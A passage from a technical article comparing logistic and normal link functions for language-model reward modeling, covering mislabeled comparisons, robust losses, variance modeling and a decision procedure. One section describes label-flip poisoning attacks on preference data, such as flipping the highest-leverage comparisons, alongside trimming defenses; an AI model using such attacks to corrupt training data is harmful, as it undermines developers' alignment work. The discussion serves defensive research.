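where γ controls how strongly it discounts surprising labels. Differentiating gives a weight of $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(\Delta)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-\Delta)^2$. At γ = 1 the loss is the Brier score minus a constant. At the default, γ = 2, it is $-3\sigma^2+2\sigma^3$, and its values at Δ and −Δ always sum to −1. The default is therefore itself a symmetric loss and has the same drawback, that it does not recover probabilities. Replacing σ with Φ leaves this conclusion unchanged.

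In one experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues trained two larger models on a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped. The figures below show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's preferred response.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Flip correction | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

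Dr. DPO guards against the worst case over a range of possible data distributions, but its loss is not redescending. As with the sigmoid loss, the flip correction did not beat DPO, and a redescending loss did best.

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the default setting gave an estimated flip rate of 24%, and 93% of the comparisons it flagged were truly flipped. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41%, but only 83% of the flagged comparisons were truly flipped. Their estimate that about 25% of the Anthropic HH labels are wrong also depends on γ, so it is rough.

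All these experiments start from the logistic loss. They support redescending losses in general but do not measure how much the normal link would gain from them. It would probably gain more than the logistic link because its uncorrected weights are larger.

### Trimming high-leverage comparisons

Trimming removes the comparisons that could do the most damage if mislabeled. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, choose these comparisons without using the labels. Under the logistic link, the weights at Δ and −Δ sum to 1, so for a log-linear policy, reversing a label changes the gradient by β times the feature difference, regardless of the current parameters. The developer can rank all comparisons by the size of this change before training and drop the top $K$, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. A softer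 version keeps the top $K$ comparisons but reduces their weights.

The normal likelihood loss lacks this property. Its two weights sum to 1.6 at a gap of 0 and 3.3 at a gap of 3, so the effect of a flip depends on the current fit. The matching loss has the property because its weights, $\Phi(-\Delta)$ and $\Phi(\Delta)$, sum to 1 at every gap.

Yang and colleagues trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes, and flipped the labels of the 30% with the largest feature differences. The KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 with soft trimming and 0.018 with full trimming. This attack is the best case for trimming, which removes exactly the flipped comparisons. Against an attack aimed at a chosen target policy, adding trimming to a quadratic penalty reduced the divergence only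 from 0.130 to 0.118.

The method discards data, here 48,000 comparisons, and at low flip rates this loss can outweigh the benefit. The guarantee fails if $K$ is too small, and a $K$ that is too large discards more good labels than necessary. The guarantees also apply only to log-linear policies, although the paper includes preliminary experiments with small nonlinear ones.

### When the label is right and the model is wrong

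Lapse terms, clipped probabilities, the sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO all reduce the influence of labels to which the model assigns very low probability. They do this both when the label is wrong and when it is correct but contradicts a confident mistake by the model. An early error can persist because the labels that would correct it contribute little to the gradient. Trimming by feature difference avoids this problem because it uses neither the label nor the model's prediction.

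The lapse term nearly equalizes the influence of mislabeled comparisons under the two links, but it makes confident errors much harder to undo under the normal link. Suppose the label is correct, the model starts with a gap of −4, and the gap itself is the parameter, growing at a rate equal to the gradient weight. Without a lapse term, the gap takes about 2 units of training time to reach zero under the normal link and 3 under the logistic. With a 5% lapse term, it takes 114 units under the normal link and 20 under the logistic. Starting from −5 with the same lapse term, it takes about 7,800 and 99 units, respectively.

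The risk of these losses preserving confident errors depends on where training starts. DPO begins with every reward gap at zero, where these losses have substantial weight, so it has no confident errors at first. A developer who continues training an existing reward model may start with many such errors.

One remedy, suggested in the University of Edinburgh notes, is to start from an ordinary fit and then turn on the lapse term. In the example with a feature gap of 10, the ordinary normal fit leaves θ at 0.32, where the reversed comparison pushes it down with a strength of 34.7. A 5% lapse term cuts that push to 0.4. The other comparisons then push θ up to 1.16, the value it would have without the reversed comparison.

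Switching to a redescending loss too late causes a different problem in a flexible model. Once the model has memorized a reversed label, its reward gap for that comparison is positive, so the label no longer looks surprising and the loss leaves the error in place. The switch should come after the model has learned the main pattern but before it fits individual mistakes. The memorization check with deliberately flipped labels can show when the model starts to fit them.

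Relabeling deals with the ambiguity more directly. Under the lapse model, the probability that a recorded label is reversed is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,F(-\Delta)}{\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,F(\Delta)}.$$

With a flip rate of 5%, the probability that a label was flipped at a gap of −3 is 97% under the normal link and 90% under the logistic. These figures assume that the model's gap is right, so it is better to use them to choose which comparisons to send to new judges than to delete or reverse labels automatically.

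Automatic deletion can still help on average. When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the Anthropic HH comparisons that their method flagged, models trained with every loss they tested gave better responses. DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. Many of the removed comparisons involved harmful requests where both responses gave the requested information, so the rankings were inconsistent. New judges could not have ranked those pairs consistently without clearer instructions.

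If new judges confirm a surprising label, the developer can assign that comparison a lower flip rate, ε. Under the normal link, lowering ε from 5% to 0.5% raises the comparison's weight at a gap of −3 from 0.08 to 0.69, which is enough for training on the label to start correcting the model.

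## Choosing between the links for a given job

A lapse term or a bounded loss removes most of the normal link's extra sensitivity to mislabeled comparisons, so a developer can also weigh other differences between the links. The normal link makes it easy to account for uncertainty in the rewards and disagreement among judges about an option. The logistic link is simpler to compute and is harmed less by a few badly wrong labels.

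### Averaging over uncertain rewards

Suppose the rewards of two options are jointly normal, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, and covariance $c$. Their difference is then normal with mean $\mu_1-\mu_2$ and, as in Thurstone's model, a total variance of

$$V = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2c.$$

A judge picks the first option when the difference is positive, so

$$P(\text{first chosen}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt V}\right).$$

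The total variance $V$ can include both uncertainty about the rewards, which shrinks as the developer collects more labels, and noise in the judgments, which doesn't. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 with a standard error of 2, and the judgment noise has variance 1. Then $V = 2^2 + 1 = 5$, and the predicted chance of a reversal is $\Phi(-3/\sqrt5)$, or 9.0%. Treating the estimated gap as exact would give 0.13%.

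The logistic link has no such formula, because the sum of a logistic and a normal variable has no simple distribution function. In practice this matters little. For the same example on the matched scale, numerical integration gives 9.2%, and dividing the logistic gap by $\sqrt5$ gives 9.3%. The closed form therefore saves computation but adds little accuracy. The two links give nearly the same result here because they differ in the shape of the noise, and the uncertainty about the gap is much larger than that noise.

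The normal link also has an exact formula for learning from one comparison. If the gap has mean $m$ and variance $v$ before the label arrives, and the noise has variance 1, the mean afterwards is

$$m + \frac{v}{\sqrt{1+v}}\;w\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right),$$

where $w$ is the normal gradient weight. When a label contradicts an estimated gap of −4, the mean rises by 2.2 if $v$ is 1 but by only 0.04 if $v$ is 0.01. A surprising label therefore has little effect on a gap that earlier data have already measured well. Under the logistic link the shift requires a numerical integral, but it never exceeds $1.702v$.

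Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, use the normal link to help a person choose a language model for regular use. In each round the user compares two models' responses to the same prompt. CUPID represents the user's opinion of all the models as a Gaussian process, which treats any set of rewards as jointly normal, so a comparison between two models also changes the estimates for similar ones. The link follows a 2005 method by Chu and Ghahramani. (Thurstone's model has a longer history in this area: *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists reinforcement learning work from 2012 to 2020 that used it.)

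CUPID's total variance $V$ is the judgment noise plus the uncertainty about both rewards, minus twice their covariance. If the noise and the two uncertainties each contribute 1, $V$ is 3 for unrelated models but only 1.2 for two similar models whose rewards have a covariance of 0.9. The formula is not exact because the distribution of the rewards stops being normal after the first label. Nguyen and colleagues approximate that distribution with a normal one centered on its peak, which is called a Laplace approximation. The same approximation works with a logistic likelihood, so in CUPID the normal link has an advantage only in the final averaging step.

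### Giving each item its own variance

Some responses divide judges more than others. Suppose a strong response beats a controversial one 84% of the time, and the controversial one beats a weak one 84% of the time. With one score per response and equal noise, the logistic link predicts that the strong response beats the weak one 96.6% of the time, and the normal link predicts 97.7%. A normal model can instead give the controversial response a variance of 3.5 and the others 0.5 each. Means of 2, 0 and −2 then reproduce both 84% shares, and the predicted share for the strong response over the weak one rises above 99.99%. The extra variance brings the controversial response's results closer to even, so the model doesn't have to place the other two close together.

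Such a model can reproduce some patterns in the log odds that a single score cannot. It still can't reproduce a cycle of majority preferences, because the option with the higher mean is always more likely to be preferred.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what language models prefer by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They varied the order of the options, fit a mean and a variance to each outcome, and treated a good fit as a sign of coherent preferences. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the method to all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten answers per pair.

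The education study measures fit by how often the model predicts the majority answer. The prediction depends only on which mean is higher, so a good result supports the ranking but not the normal curve or the fitted variances. Ten answers per pair also contain little information about the tail. If all ten agree, a 95% upper limit on the chance of the opposite answer is still 26%.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version, with a variance of 1 for every item. It fits 500 concepts to 12,500 comparisons and reports the average decisiveness of the predictions over all 124,750 pairs. The fit must extrapolate to roughly 90% of these pairs, so the link affects the result, but probably not by much. In the earlier example with two 9-to-1 preferences, the prediction for the pair nobody compared was 98.8% with the logistic link and 99.5% with the normal link.

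### When variance replaces a correction

A larger variance weakens the pull of a surprising label. Differentiating $-\log\Phi(m/\sqrt V)$ with respect to the mean gap $m$ gives a gradient weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt V}\,w\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt V}\right),$$

which is close to $|m|/V$ when $m/\sqrt V$ is very negative. The loss also pushes on the variance. At a negative gap, the push toward a higher $\log V$ is $|m|/2$ times the gradient weight on the mean. The table shows both for a mean gap of −4.

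| Total variance | Probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight on the mean | Push on log V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 10.36 | 4.23 | 8.45 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.78 | 1.19 | 2.37 |
| 9 | 9.1% | 2.39 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 25 | 21% | 1.55 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Raising the variance is useful if the label is a mistake or if judges disagree about the response. But if the label is right and the mean is wrong, raising the variance removes most of the loss without correcting the order, and the label's probability cannot rise above one half however large the variance gets.

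The effect can be large. Suppose that $m$ and $\log V$ are both free parameters with the same learning rate, starting at −4 and 0, and that the label is correct. Dividing one push by the other gives

$$\frac{d\log V}{dm} = -\frac m2, \qquad \log V = \frac{16-m^2}{4}.$$

The gap takes about 17 units of training time to reach zero, compared with 2 when the variance is fixed, and the variance rises from 1 to $e^4$, or about 55, in the process. If the parameter is the variance $V$ itself instead of its logarithm, the variance rises only to 3 and the correction takes about 4 units. The choice of parameter therefore affects how quickly training corrects the gap, even though the model can represent the same probabilities either way.

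Sharing a variance across many comparisons does not remove the problem. At $V=1$, one comparison whose label contradicts the reward ordering, with a gap of −4, pushes the shared variance up as hard as about 150 correctly ordered comparisons with gaps of 2 push it down.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) train a language model to output a mean and a variance for each response. They point out that comparisons do not determine the common scale of the means and standard deviations, so a developer has to fix it, for example by setting the average variance to 1. Cattelan explains that Thurstone's most general model, which also allows all the errors to be correlated, needs stronger restrictions because it has too many parameters.

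Even with the scale fixed, comparisons may say little about individual variances. An even split between two responses is compatible with any variance if their means are equal. Fang and colleagues therefore add two labels per response, recording whether its reward exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If the probabilities of exceeding them correspond to normal scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, then

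$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

With thresholds of 0 and 1, a response that exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it exceeded the first only 69% of the time, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2.

Fang and colleagues report better reward models and policies on four datasets where annotators often disagree. They use extra labels from other reward models or language-model judges, so the gain can't be attributed to the normal link alone. They also say that Frick (2025) found Gaussian reward models comparable to Bradley–Terry ones.

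### The case for the logistic link

The logistic gradient depends only on the residual, so the weight of each comparison is bounded and a wrong assumption about the tail does less harm than with the normal link. Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry form, which uses the logistic link, as the canonical reward model, so the standard tools already use it.

The logistic link is also much easier to extend to rankings. If judges rank several options, the corresponding Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of the ranking as a product of fractions. The first fraction is the top option's $e^r$ divided by the sum of $e^r$ over all options, and each later one is the same ratio for the options that remain. With normal errors, a ranking of $k$ options generally requires an integral in $k-1$ dimensions.

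A developer can estimate uncertainty without the normal link. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language model assign a probability to each possible rating of a response. The probability that A beats B is a finite sum over their possible ratings. The rating distribution can have two peaks when judges split into two groups, which a single normal distribution cannot represent.

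In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, Lochab and Zhang (2025) add a small network to an existing Bradley–Terry model to learn a distribution over its rewards. They first discard the roughly 25% of comparisons that contradict the original model, including any correct labels that could have exposed its mistakes.

### Rankings of documents and scores from rubrics

Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues (2025), in *zELO*, chose the normal link for training rerankers, which sort documents by their relevance to a search query. Several language models compare pairs of documents, a Thurstone fit turns the preferences into scores, and the reranker learns to predict those scores. The team started with the logistic curve but found that the normal curve fit the data better, though the paper gives no figures for the difference. (Its formula is $\tfrac12(1+\operatorname{erf}(\Delta))$,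 so a gap of 1 equals 1.41 normal units here.)

Another argument for the normal link is that, by the central limit theorem, a comparison affected by many sources of noise should have roughly normal errors. This argument is stronger for the middle of the curve than for the tail, because a mix of careful and noisy judges can make the tail much heavier than a normal one.

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), three of the resulting rerankers score 5.3 points higher on average than 11 competitors, but they also differ from those competitors in training data and method. The scores rely on judgments by language models, which may favor rerankers trained on such judgments.

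Rubric Response Theory, the grading method of Yazdani and colleagues, uses the normal link partly because it separates responses that the logistic link leaves tied. When they compared the two links on the Medical and Science datasets, the normal link never reversed the order of two responses with different numbers of passes, so it only broke ties there.

When criteria differ greatly in difficulty, the normal link can rank a response that passes fewer criteria above one that passes more. Suppose one response passes two criteria of difficulty 0 and fails a third, while another passes only the third. With equal sharpness and a standard normal prior on quality, the logistic link always ranks the first response higher. The normal link ranks the second higher once the third criterion's difficulty exceeds about 3.9. At that difficulty, the two responses have the same inferred quality, and a response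 of that quality would pass the third criterion only about 0.07% of the time. In repeated grading by Yazdani and colleagues, individual verdicts disagreed with the consensus 1.27% of the time. A pass on such a hard criterion could therefore easily be a grading error, and the normal link would reward it heavily.

Yazdani and colleagues also compared the links by ROC-AUC, the chance that a link's predictions rank a randomly chosen pass verdict above a randomly chosen fail verdict. The average over four datasets was 87.1% for the normal link, 86.3% for the logistic link and 87.2% for an asymmetric link. The normal and logistic links differed by 0.1 points each on Medical and Science, and by 1.6 and 1.3 points on the other two datasets. Each verdict also helped determine the quality score used to predict it, so the test does not show which link predicts new verdicts better.

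With the normal link, their method raised the share of criteria that one language model satisfied by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary rubric training. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points. They did not train a matching policy with the logistic link.

### Direct tests of the two links

No published study appears to have trained language-model reward models with both links on the same comparisons while controlling the share of flipped labels. Several experiments cover part of this setup. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) describes both links but tests robustness to random judgment errors only for Bradley–Terry.

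Yazdani and colleagues tested their method on corrupted rubric verdicts, but compared it with simpler scores, not with a logistic version. When they flipped 20% of verdicts at random across all criteria, the plain share of passed criteria stayed closer to the clean result than their method did. A logistic link with equal sharpness would rank responses in the same order as that share, so it may have an advantage under uniform flips. However, the comparison favored the plain share because the clean result was itself a share of passed criteria.

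Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, come closest to testing the effect of assuming the wrong link. They trained simulated robots from preferences that followed either a logistic curve or a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. Online DPO and ZPG always assumed a logistic link. ZPG, introduced in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), inverts that link to estimate the size of a reward difference, while Sign-SZPO uses only the sign of the difference. The table gives the average final return, which is the total reward a trained robot earned in an episode.

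| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic labels | HalfCheetah, linear labels | Hopper, logistic labels | Hopper, linear labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

Changing the curve also changes how noisy the labels are, so not all of the drop is due to the wrong link. Sign-SZPO does not assume a particular curve, so its loss of about 50 points on each task roughly indicates the effect of the noise. ZPG lost 388 and 248 points. The wrong link can therefore hurt performance substantially when an algorithm uses the size of the inferred gap. But a straight line differs from the logistic curve far more than the normal curve does, and Zhang and Ying did not flip any labels.

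Simulated label noise often has a different limitation, because the labels are drawn from a logistic curve, which is what the logistic link assumes. Sun and colleagues drew labels this way, and so did *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), where 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. Such errors fall mostly on close pairs and almost disappear at large gaps, where the two links differ most.

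A fairer experiment would treat the rewards from a reference model as the truth. Researchers would draw three sets of labels from them, using logistic, normal and Student-t noise, and then reverse a known share, such as 0%, 0.5%, 5% or 20%. They would reverse labels at random in one version and only on pairs with large reward gaps in another. They would train the same base model under each link on the same batches, with several random seeds. They would need to tune the learning rate and any reward penalty separately for each link.

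To choose between the links, a team would train each one with and without a learned variance, so that they could separate the effect of the link from that of the variance. They would measure the loss, reversal rate and reward scale on clean held-out labels for each range of reward gaps, with at least 1,750 comparisons near a gap of 3. They would then compare policies trained to the same KL divergence.

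This would be worth running on both a linear reward with frozen features and a fully trained network. The influence calculations suggest that the links differ most in the linear model, when the flipped labels fall on pairs with extreme features. For a network that can memorize the flipped labels, when training stops may matter more than the link.

### A decision procedure

Until such results exist, the logistic link is the safer default for a language-model reward model. The following steps identify the main exceptions.

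1. Fit a logistic model and divide its held-out gaps by 1.702. If nearly all of them lie between −2 and 2, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point. Keep the logistic link unless the job needs the variances in step 3.
2. Estimate the flip rate by relabeling a sample, then find the gap at which $\Phi(-\Delta)$ equals that rate, such as 2.58 for a flip rate of 0.5%. Beyond this gap, slips alone cause more reversals than the normal curve predicts. If many comparisons lie there, use the logistic link or add a lapse term to the normal one.
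3. Choose the normal link for a Gaussian process, or when each item needs its own variance and has enough repeated labels to estimate it. Fix the overall scale, cap the variances, and inspect items whose variance rises sharply during training. If the job only requires averaging a probability over an uncertain gap, a logistic link with a numerical integral is good enough.
4. Check how flexible the model is. With a few features, limit their range and look for high-leverage comparisons under either link. With a network that can memorize its labels, choose the stopping rule and reward penalty for each link before comparing the two.
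5. If the labels are reliable and there are enough one-sided pairs, fit both links and count held-out reversals by gap, since overall statistical tests have little power to separate them. Use the plain normal likelihood if its predictions are clearly closer at large gaps. Otherwise, keep the logistic link.
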